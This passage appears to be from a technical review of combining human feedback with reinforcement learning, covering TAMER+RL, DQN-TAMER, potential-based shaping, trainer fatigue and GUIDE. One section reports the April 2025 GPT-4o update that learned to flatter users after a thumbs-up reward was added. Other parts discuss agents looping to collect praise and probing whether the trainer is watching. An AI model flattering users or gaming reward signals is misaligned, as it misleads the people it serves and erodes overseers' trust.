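Knox and Stone compared eight ways of using an H-function in Mountain Car, where every step gives a reward of −1 until the car reaches the top of the hill. They called the general approach TAMER+RL. The H-functions came from two people who had already finished training TAMER agents, one a typical trainer and the other the best of 19. For each method, they ran a Sarsa(λ) agent at least 30 times. In each run, the agent learned from the environment reward for 500 episodes with the help of one of these H-functions.

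| How the agent uses H | What it changes | Total reward compared with Sarsa(λ) alone |
|---|---|---|
| Adds it to the reward, with a fading weight | Reward | Higher |
| Uses the highest H in each state to calculate an extra reward | Reward | Little change |
| Adds a fixed multiple of it to Q everywhere | Value | Higher |
| Trains Q to match it before learning starts | Value | No consistent gain |
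| Gives it to the Q-function as an extra input | Value | Lower |
| Gains an extra action, "do what TAMER would do" | Choice | Higher with one trainer, much lower with the other |
| Control sharing, with a fading probability | Choice | Second highest |
| Action biasing, with a fading weight | Choice | Highest |

In three of the four methods that clearly helped, the trainer's influence shrank by 2% after each episode. Knox and Stone conclude that gently pushing the agent towards the trainer's preferences and slowly withdrawing the push works best. The gain was more than a head start, since nearly all the combinations that finished ahead of Sarsa(λ) also finished ahead of a Sarsa(λ) agent with 1,000 episodes of practice.

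These results depend on the Q-function's starting values. Sarsa(λ) alone did best with every estimate starting at 0, which is optimistic when each step gives a reward of −1. But optimistic values counteract the trainer's guidance, because the estimates for recommended moves fall once the agent tries them, leaving untried moves with higher estimates. Knox and Stone therefore also started the estimates at about −120, roughly the score of a good run. With these starting values, moves that belong to a good policy gain value when the agent tries them, and almost every combination did better.

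*Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) retested the four successful methods in Mountain Car and added a second task, balancing a pole on a cart. On both tasks, action biasing and control sharing beat Sarsa(λ) and the fixed TAMER policy in total reward and final performance. Reward shaping made no significant difference to pole balancing, even with the best weight tested. Methods did better the more directly they affected the choice of action, and worse the more they changed the Q-function's updates.

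This makes sense because the agent needs the trainer's help mainly to reach useful parts of the task. Once there, it can learn correct values from the environment reward. Q-learning suits this arrangement even better than Sarsa(λ) because its update uses the highest estimated action value in the next state, regardless of which action the agent takes there. Sarsa(λ) uses the value of the action the agent takes, so its estimates partly reflect the trainer's influence on behaviour.

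### Letting the trainer step in at any time

In those experiments the trainer had finished before the reinforcement learning began. If a trainer comes and goes instead, a weight that only shrinks gives late feedback little influence. The 2012 study therefore made the weight depend on which situations the trainer had been active in and how recently. The agent keeps a value for each kind of situation. Training raises the value for similar situations, up to a limit, and all the values fade when nobody is training. The weight β is high where these values are high and close to zero elsewhere.

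Knox and Stone tested this with human training that began either in the first episode or after 20 to 25 episodes of ordinary learning. All the groups outperformed Sarsa(λ). Training from the start gave the highest average reward over a whole run. Agents trained later still made use of what they had already learned. Once training began, they did better than fresh agents in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth. But one of the researchers did all the training, and three runs per condition were too few to show statistical significance.

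### Shaping rewards that can't change the goal

Reward shaping has a version that avoids endless loops of praise. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that an agent's best policy stays the same if the extra reward F for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ assigns a number to each state. The agent gains extra reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses reward when it moves to one with lower potential. In the discounted sum of these extra rewards, the potential of every state along the way is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ of the starting state remains.

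Take the earlier example of an agent five steps from the goal with a discount factor of 0.9, where the trainer's praise made pacing back and forth worth more than reaching the goal. Now let the potential be minus the distance to the goal. The five forward steps earn 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, so walking straight to the goal is worth

1.4 + 0.9 × 1.3 + 0.81 × 1.2 + 0.729 × 1.1 + 0.656 × 1 = 5

Stepping forward earns 1.4 and stepping back costs 0.5, so pacing for ever is worth

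(1.4 − 0.9 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.81) = 5

The extra reward is the same either way, and the reward at the goal decides the matter.

Raw human marks don't have this property. A trainer would have to make the discounted total of her marks the same for every route from a given square, whether or not the agent reached the goal. In the example, she would have to match praise of 1.4 with criticism of exactly 0.5 on the way back, and the amounts change with the distance. Someone with two buttons can't give such marks, and missing marks, delays and rising standards would upset the totals even if she could. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, a designer can safely add only potential differences, because any other addition can make a poor policy look best in some task.

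The guarantee covers what the agent eventually learns, but not how long learning takes. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learning agent with these extra rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s). All the actions in a state start with the same bonus, so the potential does not favour any of them until the agent has tried some.

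A bad choice of potential can slow learning. With minus the distance as the potential, every move from the starting square begins with an estimate of −5. If the agent's first move is into a wall, it stays where it is, and the update raises the estimate for that move towards 0.9 × −5, or −4.5. The agent then keeps hitting the wall until a random move takes it to another square. Adding 10 to the potential of every square except the goal fixes this, because the estimate for hitting the wall then falls from 5 towards 4.5. Wiewiora warns that initial values below the true ones can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the size of the task.

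A designer can try to derive a potential from the H-function. The extra reward in the second row of the table above used the highest H in each state as the potential, and it had the least effect of all eight methods. Knox and Stone suspect that human feedback mainly ranks the actions within a state and contains little information about which states are better. This is especially likely with binary feedback. If a trainer gives the right move +1 in every square, the highest H is about 1 everywhere, so the potential barely differs between states.

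### Advice in any form

A potential learned during training might fit arbitrary advice better. An earlier method, dynamic potential-based advice, learns one so that the extra rewards approximate whatever advice a person gives. Its designers believed that the best policy would stay the same if the potential started at zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in the proof. The potential shifts each action's Q-value by its current value for that action, so starting it at zero does not preserve the ranking of actions.

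They confirmed this in a grid of four squares with a program that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest route. A corrected version found that route, but it learned more slowly than an agent without advice, even when the advice was good.

Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), doesn't change the environment reward. It learns a second value function from the advice, adds it to Q only when choosing an action, and reduces its weight to zero over a fixed number of episodes. PIES recovered from the bad advice, and with good advice it learned faster than plain Sarsa in a 20-by-20 grid and in pole balancing. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose the fading time separately for good and bad advice (50 and five episodes in the four-square grid), which a designer can't do without knowing how reliable the trainer is.

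PIES also differs from TAMER by taking future advice into account, which the researchers consider an advantage. With human praise this could be a drawback, because while the advice is weighted heavily, the agent may repeat the same loop of actions to collect approval.

### DQN-TAMER step by step

DQN-TAMER uses action biasing with neural networks. One network holds the Q-function and another holds the H-function, each with a single hidden layer of 100 units in the Maze and Taxi experiments. At every step the agent chooses

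the action a for which α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a) is largest

except when it makes a random move. Both weights start at 1. The full cycle runs as follows:

1. The agent observes its state and takes an action.
2. It multiplies α_h by 0.9999.
3. If a mark has arrived, the agent attaches it to each recent action that it might concern, stores these examples and trains the H-network on them at once.
4. At regular intervals, it trains the Q-network on past moves. It also trains the H-network on a random sample of all the examples stored so far.

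The Q-network has the usual DQN loss,

loss for Q = [r + γ max Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]²

where Q⁻ is the frozen copy of the network. The H-network uses Deep TAMER's loss, with equal weights for the recent actions that the mark f might concern:

loss for H = Σ [H(s, a) − f]²

In the experiments the sum covered up to three actions.

The two networks learn from separate stores. Each move adds one entry (state, action, reward and next state) to the Q-network's replay memory, but the H-network's store grows only when the trainer responds. If she marks one move in five, 100 moves add 100 entries to Q's store, and the 20 marks add about 60 to H's. A wrong mark never enters the Q-network's loss, so it can affect Q only by changing which moves the agent tries.

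DQN-TAMER trains its two networks separately and combines them only when choosing an action, so two older algorithms are special cases of it. If α_h is 0, the agent ignores H and behaves as a DQN, and if α_q is 0, it ignores Q and behaves as Deep TAMER. As α_h shrinks, a DQN-TAMER agent gradually becomes a DQN whose early experience was unusually helpful. DQN with naive shaping is not a special case, because it adds human feedback to the environment reward and so changes what Q learns.

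Poole and Lee describe the method as Deep TAMER combined with Knox and Stone's action biasing. Both parts already existed, and Arakawa and colleagues mostly contributed by combining them and testing the result with a trainer who gives imperfect feedback.

### How long the trainer's influence lasts

After n steps, α_h is 0.9999ⁿ. It halves after about 6,930 steps and reaches 1% after about 46,050.

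Suppose the Q-function correctly rates one move at 0.95 and another at 0.93, while H is −0.2 for the better move and 0.5 for the worse one. At the start, the worse move wins by 1.43 to 0.75. The better move wins only when

0.95 − 0.2α_h > 0.93 + 0.5α_h

which means that α_h has to fall below 0.02/0.7, or about 0.029. That takes about 35,550 steps. An accurate Q-function therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour while the trainer's influence is still fading.

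Because the decay counts steps, its effect depends on how well the agent is doing.

| In the maze | Steps | α_h |
|---|---|---|
| 30 direct runs to the goal | 150 | 0.985 |
| 175 episodes of 50 moves | 8,750 | 0.42 |
| 30 failed attempts of 1,000 moves | 30,000 | 0.05 |

An agent that learns quickly has short episodes, so the trainer influences it for many more of them. This is reasonable when the agent learns quickly because the advice is good. But if the advice leads to a decent route that is not the shortest, the agent may repeat that route for hundreds of episodes. An agent that wanders loses most of the trainer's guidance while it still needs it.

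DQN-TAMER's weight on the H-network also decays while the trainer is away. If she starts or returns after 46,050 steps, the H-network learns from her new feedback, but its influence on behaviour is only 1% of what it was at the start. Knox and Stone's weight handles this better because it rises again wherever someone is training. It also limits H's influence in states where the trainer has never given feedback, whereas DQN-TAMER gives H's guesses there the same weight as its well-tested predictions.

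### When Q and H have different scales

Setting both weights to 1 gives the two functions equal influence only if their values differ between actions by similar amounts. With binary feedback, H stays roughly between −1 and 1, so its predictions for two actions can differ by up to about 2. The range of Q depends on the task.

In the maze, with a discount factor of 0.95 and ignoring the small cost of each move, entering the goal from the next square is worth 1, while stepping away and coming back is worth 0.95², or 0.90. The Q-values of the two moves therefore differ by about 0.1, while their H-values can differ by as much as 2, so a confident H-function initially has about 20 times as much influence as a perfect Q-function. If H is wrong by the full 2 points, the correct move gets the higher combined score only when α_h falls below 0.05, after about 30,000 steps. This matters when a wall blocks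 the direct route, because a trainer who judges by distance will criticise the correct detour.

Taxi has the opposite problem, because a correct drop-off gives a reward of 20 while each step gives only −1. With the passenger on board and the destination one square away, driving there and dropping the passenger off is worth −1 + 0.95 × 20, or 18. Moving away first is worth 14.3. This difference of 3.7 is larger than any H can produce, so an accurate Q-function outweighs H from the first step, when α_h is still 1.

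The large scale can do harm before the agent has learned to deliver anyone. The agent's value estimates start near 0, and repeated steps without a delivery push them down, eventually towards −20. The moves that the trainer recommends lose value first because the agent tries them first, and a drop of more than 2 points is enough to cancel the advice. Optimistic starting values have the same effect in Mountain Car.

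The calculation changes if the agent clips its rewards to between −1 and 1, as DQN did for Atari games. Arakawa and colleagues list clipping among DQN's standard techniques but don't say whether they used it in Taxi. Clipping would shrink the Q-values, but it would also give a wrong drop-off the same reward as an ordinary step, −1.

A designer could instead divide Q and H by their typical differences between actions, or tune the weight for each task, as Knox and Stone did. With H mostly between −2 and 2, they set the highest weight for action biasing at 100 in Mountain Car and 200 in pole balancing, where the Q-values were far larger than in the maze. Control sharing avoids the problem because its weight is a probability, so multiplying all the rewards by 20 has no effect on it. However, the agent switches abruptly between two policies, which can make its behaviour erratic and hard for a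 trainer to judge.

### Results in Maze and Taxi

Arakawa and colleagues compared DQN-TAMER with DQN, DQN with naive shaping and Deep TAMER. Each condition had 30 runs with their distance-based simulated trainer.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Maze, no delay | DQN with naive shaping did better than DQN |
| Maze, feedback delayed by 0 to 2 steps | Naive shaping lost its advantage and did about as well as DQN |
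| Maze, high or low feedback frequency | Frequent feedback gave faster learning and higher rewards. Deep TAMER did particularly badly with infrequent feedback |
| Maze, feedback stops after 30 episodes, agent sees its coordinates or only the eight squares around it | DQN-TAMER did best in both versions |
| Taxi, feedback stops after 30 episodes | DQN-TAMER did best |

The full paper labels the two feedback frequencies "high" and "low" without giving the values of p_feedback. In a shorter workshop version, Arakawa and colleagues give a value of 0.2 for the maze where the agent sees only its surroundings, with delayed feedback that stops after 30 episodes. DQN-TAMER again beat DQN and Deep TAMER, including after the feedback stopped. The trainer would have given about 600 marks if those 30 episodes averaged 100 moves, or about 120 if they averaged 20.

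The results after feedback stops make sense, because Deep TAMER has no other source of information and stays at the level it has reached, while DQN-TAMER keeps learning from the environment reward. But the workshop version's learning curves cover about 175 episodes, and α_h would still be 0.42 at the end if the agent averaged 50 moves per episode. The curves therefore mostly show an agent that combines H and Q, and they can't confirm that it eventually reaches the best DQN policy.

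The comparison with naive shaping is harder to interpret because the two methods differ in two ways. Naive shaping adds late feedback to the reward for the wrong move, whereas DQN-TAMER spreads the feedback over three recent moves and keeps it out of Q. DQN-TAMER's advantage under delay could come from either difference or both. Adding the H-function's predictions to the reward, as Knox and Stone did, would have corrected for the delay and isolated the effect of keeping feedback out of Q.

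Potential-based shaping is also missing from the comparison. The simulated trainer already calculates the distance to the goal, and Ng and colleagues show how to build a potential from a distance estimate. If that potential worked as well as DQN-TAMER, there would be little reason to train a second network for these tasks. With a real trainer, there may be no formula for the distance, but then the simulated tests don't cover the most important case.

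All the simulated results are learning curves from small grids, without significance tests, and the paper reports only one setting of the weights and the decay. Poole and Lee describe the improvement over DQN and Deep TAMER as slight and doubt that distance-based marks represent real human feedback. They also point out that the comparison with Deep TAMER is uneven, because DQN-TAMER needs an environment reward and Deep TAMER was designed for tasks without one.

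The evidence for the general design is stronger than the evidence for this algorithm. In Knox and Stone's experiments, action biasing did best or close to best on two other tasks, with a different learning algorithm and feedback from real people. PIES, which also biases action choice and then stops, recovered from deliberately bad advice. None of these studies shows that 0.9999 is a good decay rate or that the two weights should start equal.

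### Thumbs-up marks in a GPT-4o update

Companies that train chatbots also combine user feedback with other rewards. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company combines rewards. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them with a weighted set of reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward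 signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer at 0.6 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' thumbs score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs make up a share w of the total reward, the flattering answer wins when

0.4w > 0.1(1 − w)

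or when w is above 0.2. A share of 0.15 does no harm. But if a second new signal with a share of 0.15 has the same preference, the two together make up 0.3 and the flattering answer wins. OpenAI similarly reports that its changes looked beneficial one at a time but may have tipped the balance in combination. They included better use of memory and fresher data as well as the new reward, and OpenAI did not measure how much each one contributed. The case is therefore not clean evidence against thumbs-up data, which OpenAI still considers often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

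OpenAI used the thumbs-up reward at the point in training where Knox and Stone found human feedback least reliable. Applying it to the choice of action instead and letting it fade, as DQN-TAMER does, would not fully solve the problem. In a maze, the reward defines success exactly, so the agent can safely rely on it in the end. OpenAI has no such reward to fall back on, because its primary signal is itself an imperfect estimate of a good answer.

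OpenAI also failed to catch the error in testing. It tried the update on a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks, their preferences between answers and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it, but a model that has learned to earn thumbs-up marks should do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers have become worse. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the user results were good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier post on the same update, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

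## Continuing to learn after the feedback fades or stops

Most trainers start giving less and less feedback long before they leave. Li and colleagues found that feedback from museum visitors training Super Mario agents rose early on and then fell steeply. People also stop early when nobody sets a time limit. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) let people train a Tetris agent over the internet as often as they liked for a week. All 16 people who used the ordinary TAMER controls had stopped by the time their agents had placed 2,800 pieces.

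With the simulated trainer that Arakawa and colleagues used, the silence after t_stop is easy to interpret, because it has only one cause.

### Tired, bored, satisfied or gone

A real trainer may give less feedback, or stop, because she is tired or bored with the task, because the agent now does what she wants, or because she has left the room. The lack of feedback looks the same to the agent in each case, but the best response differs.

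| Reason | What silence says about the agent's moves | What may help | Likely signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Little | Breaks, fewer requests | Marks become slower and less accurate, and improve after a rest |
| Boredom | Little | Visible progress, something new to watch | Feedback returns when the display or the behaviour changes |
| Satisfaction | They are acceptable | Keep the current behaviour | Mistakes still get a prompt "bad" |
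| Absence | Nothing | The environment reward, or a learned replacement for the trainer | No response to mistakes or questions |

The signs in the last column are plausible guesses, because researchers have rarely separated the causes. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017) gives both fatigue and the effects of training as reasons feedback may change over a session. It is also hard to tell trainers who have given up from those who are satisfied. For example, Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers mostly stopped because they saw no way to improve their agents.

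An agent could test whether its trainer is still watching by making an obvious, harmless mistake. Suppose a trainer who is watching criticises 80% of such mistakes, and the agent thinks she is equally likely to be watching or gone. One mistake without a response lowers the probability that she is watching from 50% to 17%, and a second lowers it to 4%. A single "bad" shows that she is still there, and that her earlier silence may have meant approval.

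Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) tried something similar in *How humans teach agents*, but to get more feedback rather than to make a diagnosis. Their Tetris agent chose worse moves whenever its trainer's feedback became less frequent. Its measure of frequency weighted recent moves so heavily that one piece without feedback cut it from 1 to 0.2. Thirty people trained this agent. Another 30 trained agents that chose worse moves on a schedule copied from someone else's session, and 19 trained agents that always chose the move with the highest predicted feedback.

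Across all trainers, the amount of feedback did not differ significantly, and the agents in both misbehaving groups ended up playing significantly worse. The researchers then looked only at trainers whose agents had learned to play reasonably well, since misbehaviour is hard to notice in an agent that plays badly. In this subset, the reactive agents received more feedback than the well-behaved ones, but with ten and 16 trainers the difference was only marginally significant. Knox and colleagues suspect that the extra feedback taught the agent to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, which does little to help it find the best move, or that the misbehaviour frustrated people. It therefore seems wiser for an agent to test its trainer occasionally than to make a bad move whenever the trainer goes silent.

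If people stop giving feedback once they are satisfied with the agent, those who know they are teaching it should taper off sooner than those who think they are reviewing a recording. In their other experiment, the researchers told 27 people that the agent was learning from them and 30 that they were critiquing a recording. Both groups gave feedback about equally often over 720 moves, and a statistical comparison favoured "no difference" by more than four to one. But the researchers had told everyone to press a key whenever the agent made a good or bad move, which left little room for satisfaction to affect how often people gave feedback.

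### What tiredness does to the marks

Tiredness can make feedback less accurate as well as less frequent. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model this for systems that decide case by case whether a program or a human expert should classify an image. They mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when 50 is typical. In their model, the expert's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

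accuracy = base + (peak − base) / (1 + exp[k(n − m)])

Here n is the number of cases the expert has handled, m is the number by which half the decline has happened, and k sets how sudden the decline is. In one example setting, the peak is 95%, the base is 50%, k is 0.09 and m is half the length of the session.

Suppose a trainer follows this curve in a session of 200 marks. After a five-mark warm-up, she is right 95% of the time. After 100 marks she is right 73% of the time, and after 150 she is barely above the 50% she would get by tossing a coin to choose between "good" and "bad". The earlier calculation for sign errors implies that an agent needs about 17 times as many marks at the halfway point as at the peak to tell a right move from a wrong one. Urging a tired trainer to keep going could therefore be worse than letting her stop.

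The numbers are only illustrative. The experts were simulated, and an accuracy of 50% is far better than chance when there are many possible labels. The model also assumes that an expert tires only from the cases she handles, but a trainer watching a live agent has to follow every move, including those she doesn't mark.

### Giving the trainer something to watch

Li, Hung and colleagues tested whether showing people more about an agent would hold their interest. In their Tetris experiment, 16 trainers saw a bar chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. Another 19 saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty, which was high when the current board was unlike boards that had already received feedback. The table compares both groups with the 16 who saw neither chart.

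| | No chart | Performance chart | Uncertainty chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | – | 220% more | 128% more |
| Feedback given | – | 165% more | 390% more |
| Lines cleared per game by the final agent | 927 | 1,242 | 645 |

Both charts significantly increased the amount of feedback, but the agents' final scores did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore shows that a display can keep people training for longer, but not that the agents benefit.

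The low score with the uncertainty chart may still be meaningful, because these agents received by far the most feedback. Li and colleagues think the trainers were trying to shrink the uncertainty bar. Any feedback on an unfamiliar board shrank it, whether or not the agent learned anything useful. These trainers gave feedback on a wider range of boards, including ones with pieces piled up in the middle, and those who kept to a narrower range had better agents. The researchers connect this to the management saying "you get what you measure". A designer who wants to prevent boredom should probably display progress on the task itself.

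*Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015), an extended version of the study, also compared the results with a personality questionnaire. Among trainers who saw the performance chart, those who scored higher on empathy tended to give more feedback (a correlation of 0.60). Among those who saw the uncertainty chart, the more empathetic trainers tended to have agents that performed worse (−0.73). But the researchers calculated 24 correlations and found three significant ones, when chance alone would produce about one.

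Some trainers may lose interest because their feedback seems to have no effect. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared people who evaluated an agent's actions with people who told it what to do. Those who gave instructions rated the agent as better at following their advice. Trainers who tire of evaluating actions might continue for longer if they could also suggest them.

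### Asking only when the agent is stuck

An agent can also save the trainer's energy by asking for help only when it needs it. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, propose a rule called SPARQ. The agent asks if three conditions hold:

- its performance has dropped by more than a set amount, or has not improved for a set number of steps
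- it has questions left in its budget
- enough steps have passed since its last question

The answer is an action that the agent then carries out, so it is a correction rather than evaluative feedback. The agent could use the same rule to decide when to ask for a "good" or "bad" rating. It also loses a little reward each time it asks a question.

The researchers tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube from a table. A program gave the answers, and all the agents trained for 50,000 steps.

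| When the agent asks | Successful grasps | Share of the question budget used | Return after the cost of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

SPARQ and random asking both matched constant asking with half as many questions. The researchers report that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than random asking, and they attribute the close result to the simplicity of the task. The agent receives the cube's two coordinates and outputs two coordinates for the gripper, so it learns much the same thing from the answer to almost any question. The agent that asked at every step needed only 1.33 questions per success, so most attempts ended after one action. Even constant asking used only about a quarter of the budget, so the budget was never a real limit. The experiment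 supports asking less often, but it gives no good reason to prefer SPARQ's timing.

SPARQ also needs a measure of progress, which this task provided by giving the agent extra reward for getting closer to the cube. In a maze with a sparse reward, an agent may show no progress for thousands of steps. Under SPARQ's rule, it would then ask for feedback as often as the waiting period allows until the budget ran out. That may even be the right time to ask, but the agent's requests would no longer be selective.

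Asking for feedback selectively suits a tired trainer, and it doesn't bother a satisfied one while the agent keeps improving. An unanswered question is also easier to interpret than ordinary silence, because it suggests that nobody is there. Once the trainer is gone, the agent has to rely on what it has already learned.

### Replacing the trainer with a prediction

After the trainer leaves, the agent can keep learning from the environment reward, as DQN-TAMER does while the weight on its H-function fades. This works if the feedback has already brought the agent close enough to the goal to reach it regularly. Otherwise, the agent again has to search for a rare reward by itself.

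While a person trains the agent in *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a neural network learns to predict the person's ratings. When the person stops, the network's predictions replace the ratings. The network is an H-function, but the agent treats its output as reward.

The trainer gives ratings by moving the mouse over a window beside the game. The mouse's position sets a value between −1 and 1, and the agent receives one at every step. GUIDE assumes a constant delay, so it shifts the ratings back by 2 seconds in a bowling game and by 1 second in two maze games. The researchers chose these numbers by trying the tasks themselves. The total reward for each step is then

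r = human rating + environment reward

and an existing algorithm for continuous actions, DDPG, learns from the sum with a discount factor of 0.99. To keep the prediction network from simply memorising the ratings, the researchers hold back one episode in five and stop training the network when its predictions for those episodes no longer improve.

A trainer who gives a continuous rating is never silent, but can still stop paying attention. If the trainer looks away and leaves the mouse at 0.5, the agent presumably keeps receiving 0.5 whatever it does. The prediction network learns from those ratings too.

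Adding ratings to the reward also brings back the risk that an agent will loop to collect praise. The reward in GUIDE's maze tasks happens to prevent endless looping. Each step gives a reward of −1 and finding the treasure gives 10. Since no rating exceeds 1, the total reward for a step is never above zero, so wandering for ever is worth less than finishing. The ratings can still favour a slow route. Suppose the trainer gives 0 for walking straight to the treasure and 0.5 for each step of exploring on the way. Without discounting, a direct route of six steps is worth 10 − 6 = 4, while an exploring route of ten steps is worth 10 − 10 × 0.5 = 5. After she leaves, her predicted ratings keep rewarding the detour, because GUIDE doesn't reduce their weight over time.

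### Fifty trainers and three games

Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults with no previous knowledge of the algorithms or the tasks. This is far more than in most studies of live training, many of which had fewer than ten participants and sometimes included the designers. The agents learned from images in three games:

- **Bowling:** the agent chooses where to release the ball and how to steer it, and earns a point for each pin.
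- **Find Treasure:** the agent has 15 seconds to find a treasure in a maze, and sees only the parts it has explored.
- **Hide-and-Seek:** the agent has to catch a moving opponent in a similar maze.

Each person guided an agent for ten minutes per game, or five in Bowling according to *Pref-GUIDE*, which analyses the same recordings. The agents then trained for another ten minutes with the predicted ratings.

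In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In the two mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than that of DDPG trained on the environment reward alone, and GUIDE reached DDPG's level in half the training time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE also beat a version of Deep TAMER that the researchers had adapted to continuous actions, by up to 40 points. After two minutes of guidance, GUIDE's agents were exploring more of the maze than DDPG's, which suggests that the ratings helped them search for the reward.

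The comparison with Deep TAMER is uneven because GUIDE's agents also learn from the environment reward. The main results show that agents can keep improving after the trainer leaves, but not that the predicted ratings cause the improvement. GUIDE has no comparison group of agents that had the same ten minutes of guidance and then continued with only the environment reward.

### Why some people train better agents

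Before the training, each participant took six short tests, such as clicking when the screen changed colour, predicting where a moving ball would go and recognising rotated shapes. Agents guided by the 15 people with the highest scores did better than the average agent. Recognising rotated shapes and fitting shapes together were the strongest predictors overall. In Hide-and-Seek, people with faster reactions tended to train better agents. This makes sense because the opponent keeps moving and the program shifts everyone's ratings by exactly one second. The ratings of someone who takes two seconds would be matched to the wrong moment, so measuring each trainer's delay beforehand might help slow trainers more than quick ones.

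Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024), in *CREW*, describe the software behind these experiments and report similar patterns for 50 people who trained the adapted Deep TAMER. Test scores were related to results in Find Treasure, and reaction speed was related to results in Hide-and-Seek. They decline to draw general conclusions, which is sensible because they compared several tests with several games. The two studies come from the same laboratory and use the same tests and games, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

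In both maze games, more trainers reached a given level of success with GUIDE than with Deep TAMER. But trainers still differed widely, and these differences matter more once the trainer has left, because a poor trainer who is still present may notice a problem and change her ratings, while a network that imitates her keeps rating the way she did during her ten minutes of feedback.

### When the ratings drift

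A network that imitates a trainer also depends on her using ratings consistently throughout the session. *Pref-GUIDE* examined GUIDE's recordings and found that trainers often didn't. The researchers used an image-recognition network to turn each short clip of play into a list of numbers, then arranged the clips, coloured by rating, so that similar ones lay close together. In the two maze games, neighbouring clips often had very different ratings. The researchers also picked out pairs of nearly identical clips from at least 100 steps apart, and these also had clearly different ratings. The pattern was weaker in Bowling.

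They explain this as a change of standards. A trainer may praise exploration at first and criticise it later, once she expects the agent to head for the treasure. The pictures show that ratings were inconsistent, but careless ratings or varying delays could also have caused this. A change of standards is more believable given the earlier dog-training experiment, in which people rated the same step differently depending on past behaviour.

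A shift in standards can make a network prefer the wrong behaviour even if the trainer is perfectly consistent at any given moment. Suppose she gives these ratings:

| | Exploring | Heading for the treasure |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | +0.6 (80 clips) | +0.8 (20 clips) |
| Late in the session | −0.4 (20 clips) | +0.2 (80 clips) |
| Average over all clips | +0.40 | +0.32 |

She prefers heading for the treasure to exploring, both early and late. But the agent did most of its exploring while her ratings were generous, so a network that predicts her average rating assigns exploring the higher value.

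### Comparisons within five seconds

*Pref-GUIDE* avoids this problem by comparing only ratings that the trainer gave close together. It takes ten consecutive clips, which cover about five seconds, and forms every possible pair:

10 × 9 / 2 = 45 comparisons

In each pair, the clip with the higher rating wins, unless the ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range, in which case the pair counts as a tie. On a scale from −1 to 1 this margin is 0.1, so ratings of 0.30 and 0.35 tie, but 0.30 and 0.45 do not. The window then moves forward by one clip and the process repeats.

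A reward network learns from these comparisons to give each clip a value. The formula for B-Pref's stochastic teacher turns the difference between two clips' values into the probability that one is preferred to the other. Training adjusts the values so that these probabilities match the recorded preferences as closely as possible, with a tie counting as 0.5. In the example above, heading for the treasure wins its comparisons both early and late, so the network gives it the higher value.

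At two ratings per second, ten minutes of feedback produces 1,200 ratings and 1,191 windows, which yield about 53,600 comparisons. Because the windows overlap, these comparisons cover only about 10,800 distinct pairs of clips, and pairs of neighbouring clips appear up to nine times. The method therefore gets many more training examples from the same ratings, but the extra examples add no new opinions from the trainer.

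It also discards information. If a trainer's ratings rise over ten minutes because the agent has improved, the comparisons hide that rise just as they would hide a change in her mood. Two ways of moving through the maze that never occur within the same five seconds can be compared only indirectly, through other clips. Still, the agents did worse when the researchers removed either the short window or the tie margin.

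The tie margin also partly deals with a trainer who has stopped paying attention. If her mouse stays still for ten seconds, every comparison from that stretch is a tie, so the network doesn't learn a false preference. But it does learn to value those clips equally, which could hide differences she would have marked if she had been watching.

### Letting fifty trainers vote

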